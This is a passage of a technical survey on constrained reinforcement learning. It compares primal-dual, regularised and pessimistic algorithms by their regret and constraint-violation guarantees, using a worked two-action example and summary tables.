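The linear programs take more computation than their number of variables suggests. A solver typically goes through a program's coefficients many times, and with 1,000 states, the flow equations of OptCMDP-bonus alone can contain about 80 million transition probabilities. The dual methods go through a similar number of terms only twice, although OptDual-CMDP must also search for the most favourable transition probabilities for each state and action.

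OPDOP's count leaves out the sum over next states in $\phi(s,a)$. Ding and colleagues suggest computing this sum analytically where possible and otherwise estimating it from random samples. Triple-Q avoids the sum and needs only two table updates per step, plus a reset of the tables' counts and bonuses once per frame. However, its regret bound grows as $K^{4/5}$, compared with $\sqrt K$ for OPDOP. At a million episodes, $K^{4/5}$ is about 63,000 and $\sqrt K$ is 1,000.

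## Why primal-dual learning oscillates, and how to stop it

In the two-action example, OptDual-CMDP had a small weak violation but a strong violation that grew linearly with the number of episodes. This happens because the policy and the multiplier keep cycling, even when the agent knows the environment perfectly.

### The cycle in the two-action example

Suppose the agent knows all the rewards and utilities. It plays fast when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and careful otherwise, and $\lambda$ starts at 0.6. Each fast episode raises $\lambda$ by $0.6\eta$, and each careful one lowers it by $0.4\eta$. These changes balance when the agent plays fast in 40 per cent of episodes, and it settles into a cycle of five episodes, two fast and three careful.

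| | Each fast episode | Each careful episode | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in utility | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Reward lost compared with $\pi^*$ | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Shortfall, without offsetting | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Reward lost, without offsetting | 0 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Strong violation is therefore $0.24K$ and strong regret is $0.144K$. After 10,000 episodes they are 2,400 and 1,440, while weak violation and weak regret are both zero.

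A smaller step size does not help. It keeps $\lambda$ closer to 0.6, but the agent's choice depends only on whether $\lambda$ is above or below 0.6, so the sequence of actions stays the same.

The average of the agent's policies plays careful with probability 0.6, just like $\pi^*$. But each policy either always plays fast or always plays careful, so the policies never get closer to $\pi^*$.

### Small policy steps do not stop it

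OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes its action probabilities gradually instead of jumping between fast and careful. Let $p$ be the probability of careful, and let both updates use the step size $\eta$. The distance from the solution, where $p$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.6, can be measured by

$$\Phi=0.6\log\frac{0.6}{p}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{1-p}+\frac12(\lambda-0.6)^2 .$$

The two logarithmic terms are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi^*$ and the current policy. One update changes this divergence by about $\eta(\lambda-0.6)(p-0.6)$ and the squared term by about $\eta(\lambda-0.6)(0.6-p)$, so the two changes cancel except for a small positive amount of order $\eta^2$. The policy and multiplier therefore circle the solution and drift slowly outwards, until $\lambda$ reaches its lower limit of 0.

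If the agent starts with $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$ and takes very small steps, $\lambda$ ends up swinging between 0 and 1.2, and $p$ between about 0.31 and 0.85. Each cycle takes about $13.5/\eta$ episodes and has a total shortfall of $1.2/\eta$, the amount needed to raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.2. Strong violation therefore grows by about 0.09 per episode, which is less than the greedy agent's 0.24, but the total is still proportional to $K$.

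### Two ways to damp the cycle

Last-iterate convergence means that the latest policy, not just the average of all the policies so far, approaches the optimum. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved this for two methods in a known environment with discounted rewards.

One of them, OPG-PD, predicts where the cycle is heading. At each update, the agent takes a trial step based on its previous evaluation, evaluates the policy and multiplier it reaches, and uses the result to take the real step from where it started. (The O stands for "optimistic", which doesn't refer to exploration bonuses here.) The distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per update, but this factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1. The proof requires that the agent has some chance of starting in every state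 and that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies.

The other method, RPG-PD, adds regularisation terms that give the policy and the multiplier a single solution to settle at. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ updates to bring both the reward and the utility within $\varepsilon$ of their targets.

Ding and colleagues compared RPG-PD and OPG-PD with an ordinary primal-dual method in a simulation. The ordinary method oscillated, so its last policy violated the constraint, while the other two met it at the end. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward. RPG-PD oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower reward because of its extra terms.

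### The regularised method in an unknown environment

Müller and colleagues extended regularisation to several constraints and to an agent that must explore. Their Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi+\lambda(V_g^\pi-b)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\frac12\lambda^2\Big),\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=-\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

The policy's entropy, $\mathcal H$, is higher when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. The policy player maximises $\mathcal L_\tau$, so the entropy term encourages it to mix actions. The other player minimises $\mathcal L_\tau$, so the quadratic term discourages a large multiplier. The strength of both terms is set by $\tau$.

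The policy update is the same as in OptPrimalDual-CMDP, with $\eta$ as its step size, except that $Q^k$ is now the Q-function for the reward $r+\lambda_k g-\tau\log\pi_k$. The last term of this reward is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes. The multiplier update gains a factor of $1-\eta\tau$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\text{Proj}_{[0,\Lambda]}\Big((1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta\,(b-V_g^{\pi_k})\Big).$$

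In the two-action example, the policy update becomes

$$\log\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=(1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}+\eta(\lambda_k-0.6).$$

The factor $1-\eta\tau$, which would be 1 without regularisation, shrinks the log-odds and the multiplier slightly towards zero in each update. If $\eta$ is small enough compared with $\tau$, this shrinkage outweighs the outward drift of order $\eta^2$, and the iterates spiral inward instead of circling.

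The spiral ends slightly away from the true solution. With $\tau=0.1$, it ends at $p=0.538$ and $\lambda=0.615$, with a shortfall of 0.062. With $\tau=0.01$, the shortfall is only 0.006, but convergence takes about a hundred times as many episodes. With the best step size for each $\tau$, the distance to the end point falls tenfold in about 120 episodes when $\tau=0.1$ and in about 11,000 when $\tau=0.01$.

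To explore, the agent replaces the true values with optimistic estimates. It also adds a bonus to the entropy, because the entropy of later steps depends on the unknown transitions. Each episode requires only a few policy evaluations and no linear program.

With high probability, strong regret and strong violation are both at most of order $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like $K^{-1/14}$, and halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. This slow rate comes partly from the proof, which bounds the violation by terms proportional to $\tau\Lambda$ and $1/\Lambda$. To make both small, $\Lambda$ must grow with $K$ while $\tau$ shrinks even faster. The theorem uses the Slater margin to set $\eta$ and $\Lambda$, although Müller and colleagues say the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the CMDP.

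The experiment compares the method with OptPrimalDual-CMDP on a randomly generated problem with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint. The utility is roughly one minus the reward, plus noise, because if reward and utility are unrelated, the agent can satisfy the constraint easily and no oscillation appears. Results are averaged over five runs, using the best of six settings for each algorithm.

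The plain algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the experiment. With regularisation, the oscillations died down and the policies settled near the optimal safe policy. The plain algorithm did better on the weak measures, and its weak regret could be negative, because its policies earned more than $\pi^*$ by violating the constraint. The experiment shows that the oscillations persist under exploration and estimation error, but it covers only one small problem built to produce a conflict. The settings were chosen by trial because, with the theorem's settings, the benefit of regularisation takes many episodes to appear.

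### CPD-PO: a multiplier that switches

The optimistic linear program has strong bounds of order $\sqrt K$ but requires heavy computation. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues reach the same order with a primal-dual method called CPD-PO. It always sets the multiplier to one of two extremes instead of using regularisation.

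After each episode, the agent optimistically estimates the utility of the policy it has just played. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the agent sets the multiplier $\lambda_k$ to 0. Otherwise, it sets $\lambda_k$ to $\Lambda=(H+1)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the Slater margin. The agent then updates its policy using the combined reward at this multiplier.

If the estimates are exact, a policy with probability $p$ of careful in the two-action example scores

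$$1-0.6p-5\,[0.6-p]_+ ,$$

since $\Lambda=2/0.4=5$. The score is 0.64 at $p=0.6$, but 0.58 at $p=0.7$ and only 0.2 at $p=0.5$. With a fixed multiplier of 0.6, every mixture scored 0.64. The switching multiplier makes the right policy the only best one.

The combined reward now changes abruptly from one episode to the next, depending on the agent's own policy, so a learner designed for a fixed reward would have no guarantee. CPD-PO therefore updates its policy with PO-DB, an algorithm by Luo, Wei and Lee for rewards that an adversary may change every episode. PO-DB guarantees that the total score is within order $\sqrt K$ of the total for any fixed policy, including $\pi^*$.

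The strong bounds follow because no episode can offset another. Let $x_k=[b-V_g^{\pi_k}]_+$ be the shortfall in episode $k$. Ignoring estimation errors, $\pi_k$ scores $V_r^{\pi_k}-\Lambda x_k$, and $\pi^*$ scores at least $V_r^{\pi^*}$. Strong duality limits the extra reward from a shortfall to $\lambda^*x_k$, so

$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}+\Lambda x_k\;\ge\;(\Lambda-\lambda^*)\,x_k\;\ge\;0 .$$

The left side is at most the amount by which $\pi^*$ outscores $\pi_k$, and these amounts add up to order $\sqrt K$. Since the left side is never negative, it is at least the reward lost in that episode, with negative losses set to zero. Its sum over episodes is therefore an upper bound on the strong regret. The strong violation is at most the same sum divided by $\Lambda-\lambda^*$, and $\Lambda-\lambda^*$ is at least $1/\rho$.

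The agent must know $\rho$, or a positive lower bound on it, to set $\Lambda$. The regret bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, but the violation bound does not depend on $\rho$, because a small margin increases the penalty as much as it increases the learner's error. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the violation bound is about 3.2 million $\sqrt K$. It drops below the trivial limit of $20K$ only after 26 billion episodes, compared with 160,000 for OptCMDP.

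Two later algorithms have $\sqrt K$ bounds without the Slater condition, so they also apply to problems where no policy exceeds the threshold. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves such a bound for strong violation. In *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025), the multiplier rises after a shortfall and never falls.

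### Guarantees for the latest policy

A strong bound of order $\sqrt K$ limits the total shortfall, but it still allows a large shortfall in the last episode, or an endless series of bad episodes that become steadily rarer. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) rules out the endless series.

A uniform-PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee limits how many episodes can have an error above $\varepsilon$, however long the agent continues. With high probability, the limit holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once. For the algorithm UOpt-RPGPD, the limit is of order $1/\varepsilon^7$ for both reward and utility, so its policies converge to an optimal one, and strong regret and strong violation over $K$ episodes are at most of order $K^{6/7}$.

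UOpt-RPGPD uses the same kind of regularised updates as Müller's method, but $\tau$ and $\eta$ shrink as learning goes on. In the two-action example, a fixed $\tau$ of 0.1 would keep the agent near $p=0.538$ forever, whereas shrinking $\tau$ moves the end point of the spiral towards 0.6. The agent also doesn't need to choose the number of episodes in advance.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, which adds a safety allowance $\kappa_k$ to the threshold $b$ in episode $k$. The allowance shrinks like $k^{-1/6}$. The errors from optimisation, estimation and regularisation shrink at least as fast, up to logarithms, so a large enough allowance covers them in every episode from some point on. Strong violation then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. The allowance reduces reward in proportion to $\kappa_k$,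 and these losses add up to order $K^{5/6}$ over $K$ episodes.

The violation may still be large before it levels off. The analysis applies only once the allowance is at most half the Slater margin, and that half is 0.2 in the two-action example. If $\kappa_k$ were exactly $k^{-1/6}$, it would take 15,625 episodes to fall to 0.2, and the theorem's allowance is larger. Zuo and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which they multiplied the allowance by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical value was too cautious. FlexDOME kept violations near zero and earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGPD when the threshold was fixed. This supports the general approach but does not test the allowance used in the proof.

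The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Violation term at $K=10^6$ | Guarantee for the latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | $K^{13/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ | 373,000 | Near-optimal after a preset number of episodes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | $K^{6/7}$ | $K^{6/7}$ | 139,000 | Converges |
| CPD-PO | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | 1,000 | None |
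| FlexDOME | $K^{5/6}$ | Near-constant | Near-constant | Near-optimal and meets the constraint |

The regularised methods may be much faster than earlier bounds imply. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the multiplier's upper limit does not have to grow as the target error shrinks. If the limit is a large enough constant, the regularised solution falls short of the constraint by exactly $\tau$ times its multiplier, as in the two-action example, where $0.1\times0.615=0.062$. So $\tau$ can be proportional to the target error $\varepsilon$ instead of its square. In problems with few states, this reduces the number of episodes needed for an accurate last policy from order $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$. However, the bound contains a factor of $H^{16}$, which is more than $10^{20}$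 for 20 steps.

The method also works with a linear or more general approximation of the values, so the bound need not depend on the number of states. In a small simulation with 15,000 policy updates, regularisation greatly reduced the oscillation of the latest policy.

Rates have also improved for a known environment. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regularised method needs about $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ updates for discounted problems with several constraints. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes $10^7$ updates, compared with $10^{12}$ for RPG-PD and $10^{20}$ in Müller's analysis of a known environment. If the agent takes two policy steps per multiplier update instead of one, the exponent falls to 2.75, and it approaches 2 as the number of policy steps per update grows. These rates require the method to start from an accurate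 solution for the first multiplier.

### When surpluses may offset shortfalls

Müller and colleagues argue that a weak bound is uninformative if a safe episode cannot make up for an unsafe one. In some applications it can, so their argument does not apply there.

In the two-action example, the strong measure exaggerates the difference between the oscillating agent and $\pi^*$. The oscillating agent plays fast in 40 per cent of episodes on a fixed schedule, and $\pi^*$ does so at random. Both get a utility of 0 in those episodes and 1 in the others. The strong violation is $0.24K$ for the oscillating agent and zero for $\pi^*$ only because it is calculated from each policy's expected utility, not the utility the agent received.

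The difference matters when episodes are long. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps with the same choice at every step, and the threshold is 600. Under $\pi^*$, the total utility is within about 30 of 600 in 95 per cent of episodes. The oscillating agent keeps one policy for the whole episode, so its total is either 0 or 1,000. If a total of 0 means a wrecked vehicle or a patient harmed under anaesthesia, surplus utility in later episodes does not undo the harm.

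A budget constraint is meant to allow offsetting. An advertiser with a fixed monthly budget can spend more on one day and less on the next, and the weak total measures exactly how far the month's spending exceeds the limit. A strong measure would count every expensive day as a violation, even if the month ended within budget. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation* lists advertising budgets as an application of CMDPs, but its argument against offsetting is based on driving.

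Even when the constraint is a budget, savings can offset overspending only if they come before the accounting period ends. With $\eta=0.01$, the gradual cycle in the two-action example lasts about 1,350 episodes, and several hundred consecutive episodes violate the constraint. If each episode is a day, the advertiser would exceed the budget every month for more than a year before the savings began. A weak bound over all $K$ episodes does not prevent this.

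Training in a simulator is the other case where a weak guarantee can be enough, but the engineer still has to turn the $K$ policies into something usable. With few states and an accurate model, the engineer can average their occupancy measures and recover a single policy, which in the two-action example takes the careful action with probability 0.6. This is rarely practical with neural networks, so the engineer would have to draw one of the policies at random, and Lu and colleagues object that the one drawn may violate the constraint badly.

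## Meeting the constraint in every episode

The optimistic linear program and the primal-dual methods allow violations while the agent learns. If the agent knows a safe policy in advance, it can instead satisfy the constraint in every episode, with high probability. It earns less reward as a result, and how much less depends mainly on how much slack the safe policy has.

### Why the agent needs prior knowledge

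Suppose the agent in the two-action example faces two buttons, one fast with a utility of 0 and one careful with a utility of 1, but doesn't know which is which. If it presses the left button with probability $p$, its expected utility is $p$ if the left button is careful and $1-p$ if the right one is. These two values sum to 1, so they cannot both reach the threshold of 0.6. Every first policy therefore breaks the constraint in at least one of the two possible environments.

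Both environments have a Slater margin of 0.4, so knowing that some policy has slack doesn't help the agent. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) make this point for CMDPs in general in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) cite a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can stay safe with high probability and also keep its regret growing more slowly than $K$. The proof applies even to bandit problems, which have a single state.

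A baseline policy $\pi_0$ with margin $d$ gives the agent a safe policy for the first episode and some slack for trying other actions. If the agent knows that the left button has a utility of 1, it can safely press the right one 40 per cent of the time, whatever the right one's utility. If it knows only that pressing left with probability 0.6 gives a utility of exactly 0.6, it has a safe policy but no slack, and any change might break the constraint.

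### OptPess-LP: wait, then check every policy

Liu and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on zero violation, designed OptPess-LP for an agent that knows $\pi_0$ and $d$. The agent keeps the same averages and transition frequencies as in OptCMDP, with a confidence radius $\beta_h(s,a)$ that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it shifts the utility down and the reward up:

$$\underline g_h=\bar g_h-(1+SH)\,\beta_h,\qquad \tilde r_h=\bar r_h+\Big(1+SH+\frac{4H(1+SH)}{d}\Big)\beta_h .$$

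In the utility penalty, the 1 covers the error in the average utility, and $SH$ covers the errors in the $S$ next-state probabilities, each of which can be multiplied by up to $H$.

Let $\underline V_g^{\pi}$ be the expected total of $\underline g$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and the observed transition frequencies are correct. The agent chooses its policy as follows:

- If $\underline V_g^{\pi_0}\le b+d/2$, it plays the baseline.
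- Otherwise it considers every policy with $\underline V_g^{\pi}\ge b$ and plays the one with the highest expected total of $\tilde r$, which it finds with a linear program of about $SAH$ variables.

As long as the confidence ranges are correct, a policy's true utility is at least its pessimistic estimate, so every policy that passes the check meets the constraint. In the early episodes even the baseline fails the check. The agent plays the baseline anyway, because it is already known to be safe. The new data reduce the penalty on the actions that the baseline takes. Once the baseline passes by a margin, policies close to it pass too, and the agent can gradually move away from it.

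In the two-action example, suppose the baseline always plays careful, so $d=0.4$. As before, the agent knows the rewards, uses a confidence radius of $1/\sqrt n$, and never estimates a utility below 0. Its pessimistic estimate for careful is $1-1/\sqrt n$, which exceeds 0.8 after 26 plays. From then on it plays careful with probability $0.6/(1-1/\sqrt n)$, which starts at 0.746 and falls towards 0.6. After 10,000 episodes it has never violated the constraint and has earned about 94 less reward than $\pi^*$. The optimistic agent earned about 76 more than $\pi^*$, but its total violation was about 127.

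### Why the reward bonus grows as the margin shrinks

OptCMDP's guarantee relies on $\pi^*$ being a candidate in every episode. A pessimistic check usually excludes $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ often has no slack and any penalty puts it below the threshold. With only an ordinary bonus, the agent might never learn about the actions that $\pi^*$ takes.

Suppose there are three actions and the threshold is 0.6.

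| Action | Reward | True utility | Agent's lower estimate of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Untested | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The best policy always takes the untested action. But each untested play has an apparent utility shortfall of 0.6, so to pass the check the agent must offset it with six baseline plays, each with a surplus of 0.1. Those seven plays give a total reward of 1, while seven plays of the familiar action give 3.5. So even if the agent is given the untested action's true reward of 1, it takes the familiar action forever and earns 0.5 less per episode than the best policy. It will try the untested action only if the bonus on it exceeds 2.5. If the baseline's utility were 0.65, each untested play would need 12 baseline plays, and the bonus would have to exceed 5.5.

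The same reasoning gives the factor $H/d$ in the general case. Suppose $\pi^*$ misses the threshold by $e$ in the check. If we ignore uncertainty about the baseline, a mixture that plays $\pi^*$ with probability $d/(d+e)$ and the baseline otherwise just passes. It earns at most $He/(d+e)$ less than $\pi^*$. If the reward bonus is $\alpha$ times the utility penalty, the mixture's bonus is about $\alpha de/(d+e)$. This offsets the loss when $\alpha\ge H/d$. With 20 steps, this factor is 10 for $d=2$ and 200 for $d=0.1$.

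With this bonus, the chosen policy's optimistic reward is again at least the true reward of $\pi^*$, and regret is again at most the gap between optimistic and true values. But the larger bonus also widens that gap. The regret bound, leaving out logarithms, is

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{d}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(d,d^2)} .$$

The first term is $H/d$ times OptCMDP's. The second includes the regret from the initial period, when the agent plays only the baseline. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $d=1$, the bound on this period is about 640 million episodes, even without constants and logarithms.

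### DOPE and DOPE+: smaller penalties

The long wait also occurs in experiments. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it played the baseline for long stretches, during which its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes.

DOPE keeps the reward bonus and the pessimistic check but adds a second kind of optimism by letting the agent choose a plausible transition model along with the policy, as OptCMDP does. A policy may look safer under the chosen model than under the true one, so DOPE makes its utility penalty large enough to cover the difference. DOPE also uses narrower ranges for the transition probabilities, so its penalty for transition errors is about $H\sqrt{S/n}$ instead of $HS/\sqrt n$. The leading term of its regret bound is $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/d$, an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

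In one experiment, a wireless base station streamed media to a device with a buffer of up to 20 packets. A fast service delivered a packet with probability 0.9 per step and a slow one with probability 0.1. The agent had to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service in at most five of ten steps on average. The baseline policy used only a fifth of this allowance. In results averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated the constraint, while OptCMDP violated it substantially. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to a square-root rate, but the regret of OptPess-LP was still growing linearly at the end. A less cautious baseline reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

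*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces DOPE+, which reduces the penalty further. DOPE assumes that a transition error can change the estimated utility by up to $H$ at every step, but the value of the next state cannot vary that much at every step. An episode's total utility lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most of order $H^2$. By the law of total variance, the variances due to the individual transitions add up to no more than this. They therefore average at most order $H$ per step, which corresponds to a typical variation of order $\sqrt H$.

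The main coefficient of the penalty falls from $2H$ to $8\sqrt H$. With 100 steps this is a drop from 200 to 80, but with 20 steps only from 40 to 36. The regret bound becomes

$$\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}}{d}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{d^2}.$$

With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $d=1$, the leading term of the regret bound is about $506{,}000\sqrt K$ for OptPess-LP, $160{,}000\sqrt K$ for DOPE and $36{,}000\sqrt K$ for DOPE+. The second term for DOPE+ is 12.8 billion, which exceeds any possible regret for the first 640 million episodes. When $K$ is large and $d$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, the DOPE+ bound is within a factor of about $\sqrt S$ of the best any algorithm can achieve without a constraint.

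Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a CMDP with three states and 30 steps, over 200,000 episodes and five runs. Neither violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret. The penalty in the DOPE+ theorem includes a term of $10^4H^2S^2/n$, times a logarithmic factor. In this problem, that term would exceed 400 per step even after 200,000 visits, so no policy would pass the check and the agent would keep using the baseline policy. The experiment presumably used smaller constants, in which case it supports the design of the penalty but not the theorem's guarantee, which was proved for the larger constants.

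### S-OPS: mixing an untested policy with the baseline

The agent can try a policy before it passes the check. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm S-OPS does this by running an unproven policy some of the time and the baseline the rest. They designed it for rewards that may change between episodes, but its safety rule doesn't depend on the rewards changing.

The agent first picks a candidate that meets the constraint under optimistic estimates, so it may be unsafe. It then computes an upper bound $w$ on the candidate's expected cost. Let $\ell$ be the cost limit and $c_0$ the baseline's expected cost, so that $d=\ell-c_0$. If $w$ exceeds $\ell$, the agent plays the baseline with probability

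$$p_0=\frac{w-\ell}{w-c_0}$$

and the candidate otherwise. If $w$ is within the limit, it always plays the candidate.

In the two-action example, if the cost is 1 minus the utility, the limit is 0.4 and the baseline, always playing careful, has a cost of 0. If the upper bound on the candidate's cost is 0.7, the agent plays the baseline with probability $0.3/0.7=3/7$. The expected cost is then at most $\frac47\times0.7=0.4$, which meets the limit. If new data lower the bound to 0.5, the agent plays the baseline with probability 1/5. Once the bound reaches 0.4, the agent no longer needs the baseline.

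In the first episode the agent knows nothing about the candidate, so $w=1$ and it plays the baseline with probability 0.6. It still has a 40 per cent chance of learning something about the candidate, whereas OptPess-LP would spend 26 episodes on the baseline. In general, the agent plays the candidate with probability at least $d/H$.

Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt K/\min(d,d^2)$, leaving out the size of the problem. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, from October 2026, Zuo and Stradi improve this to $\sqrt K/d$ for the same algorithm. Rearranging the mixing rule gives

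$$p_0\,d=(1-p_0)(w-\ell).$$

The expected number of baseline episodes is therefore $1/d$ times the sum of $(1-p_0)(w-\ell)$. Each term is the candidate's apparent excess cost, weighted by the chance that the agent plays the candidate and so collects data that reduce the excess. The sum grows only as $\sqrt K$. The original analysis did not use these weights, so it had to assume the smallest possible chance of playing the candidate, $d/H$, which added a factor of $H/d$.

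### MA-OPS: first find a better baseline

A baseline with little slack makes exploration very slow. Suppose the baseline in the two-action example plays careful with probability 0.61, so that $d=0.01$. In the first episode, S-OPS would play an unknown candidate with probability 1.6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when the baseline is always careful. The Slater margin $\rho$ is 0.4 in both cases, because the environment is the same.

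Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by looking for a policy with more slack and ignores the reward until it has found one. The search repeats four steps:

1. The agent finds the policy and plausible model with the largest slack under optimistic estimates. This slack, $\bar\rho$, is at least the true $\rho$ with high probability.
2. If $d$ is at least $\bar\rho/2$, the agent keeps its original baseline and ends the search.
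3. Otherwise it computes a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's slack. If this is at least $\bar\rho/2$, the policy becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
4. If neither test succeeds, the agent mixes the new policy with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule until it has played the new policy once. It then updates its estimates and starts again.

Either way, the agent ends up with a baseline whose margin is at least $\rho/2$ and runs S-OPS with it for the remaining episodes. The mixing rule keeps the agent safe during the search.

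The search takes of order $1/(d\rho)$ episodes. To estimate a margin of $\rho$ accurately enough, the agent must play new policies about $1/\rho^2$ times. Before each of these plays it needs, on average, as many baseline episodes as the policy's apparent shortfall divided by $d$. The shortfalls shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so over $1/\rho^2$ plays they add up to about $1/\rho$, and dividing by $d$ gives $1/(d\rho)$. The regret is of order

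$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho}+\frac1{d\rho}.$$

With $d=0.01$, $\rho=0.4$ and a million episodes, this expression is 2,750, while $\sqrt K/d$ is 100,000.

### The price of safety

Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can have a better regret bound in terms of $K$, $d$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithmic factors. A safe algorithm here is one that, in every environment with these margins, satisfies the constraint in all episodes with high probability. For any such algorithm, there is an environment with one state and three actions where the regret is of order $\sqrt K/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ with probability at least about 5/8. The theorem covers margins up to 1/8 and $K\ge1/(d\rho)$.

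The first term comes from two environments that differ only in the cost of one high-reward action. In the first, this cost is exactly at the limit, and in the second it exceeds the limit by about $1/\sqrt K$, too little for the agent to detect reliably in $K$ episodes. To meet the constraint in the second environment, the agent must offset the excess by taking other actions with a probability of about $1/(\rho\sqrt K)$, since their costs are at most $\rho$ below the limit. Because it can't tell the environments apart, it does the same in the first, where it unnecessarily loses about $\sqrt K/\rho$ in reward over $K$ episodes.

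For the second term, two high-reward actions swap their costs between the environments, so the action with slack $\rho$ is different in each. Until the agent knows which action that is, it can safely take these two actions in only about a fraction $d/\rho$ of episodes. It needs about $1/\rho^2$ observations to tell them apart, which takes about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes. With $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$, that is about 100 observations and 1,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

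Stradi and colleagues had already shown that the term $\sqrt K/\rho$ is unavoidable for any algorithm whose strong violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. OptCMDP avoids this term because its violation may grow at the rate of $\sqrt K$.

### When the agent knows no baseline

Without a baseline, the agent cannot rule out early violations, but it can keep their total below a constant. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, assumes that some policy has a margin of $d$ and that the agent knows $d$ but not the policy. It uses optimistic estimates of both reward and utility and raises the threshold by an allowance $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$. The multiplier update is

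$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+b+\epsilon_k-\tilde V_g^k\big]_+ ,$$

where $\tilde V_g^k$ is the optimistic estimate of the current policy's utility. The agent finds each new policy by backward induction, with $\lambda_k/(dH\sqrt k)$ as the weight on the utility.

Adding up the updates gives

$$\sum_k\big(b-V_g^{\pi_k}\big)\le\sum_k\big(\tilde V_g^k-V_g^{\pi_k}\big)+\lambda_{K+1}-\sum_k\epsilon_k .$$

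The estimation errors and the final multiplier grow like $\sqrt K$, but the allowances, summed over episodes, grow at the same rate and are large enough to cancel them. This leaves a bound that is constant in $K$ but can be very large. The proof requires the allowance to fall to half the margin, which takes on the order of $H^4S^3A/d^2$ episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $d=1$, this is again 640 million. The bound also covers only weak violation.

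CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, has a stronger guarantee and doesn't need the margin as an input. In a first phase, one learning algorithm chooses policies to reduce the violation while another puts more weight on whichever constraint is worst. The phase ends when the data show that the policies have had enough slack on average. S-OPS then uses a random draw from these policies as its baseline, with an estimated margin of at least $\rho/2$. With high probability, violations occur only in the first phase, so even the strong violation is bounded by a constant of order $1/\rho^4$. The factor $1/\rho^4$ is about 39 for $\rho=0.4$ but 100 million for $\rho=0.01$.

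The table leaves out logarithms and the size of the problem. For OptPess-PrimalDual, $d$ is the known margin of an unknown policy.

| Method | What the agent knows | Regret | Regret term for $K=10^6$, $d=0.01$, $\rho=0.4$ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Baseline and $d$ | $\sqrt K/d+1/\min(d,d^2)$ | 110,000 | None |
| DOPE+ | Baseline and $d$ | $\sqrt K/d+1/d^2$ | 110,000 | None |
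| S-OPS | Baseline and $d$ | $\sqrt K/d+1/d$ | 100,100 | None |
| MA-OPS | Baseline and $d$ | $\sqrt K/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ | 2,750 | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Only $d$ | $\sqrt K/d+1/d^2$ | 110,000 | Constant (weak) |
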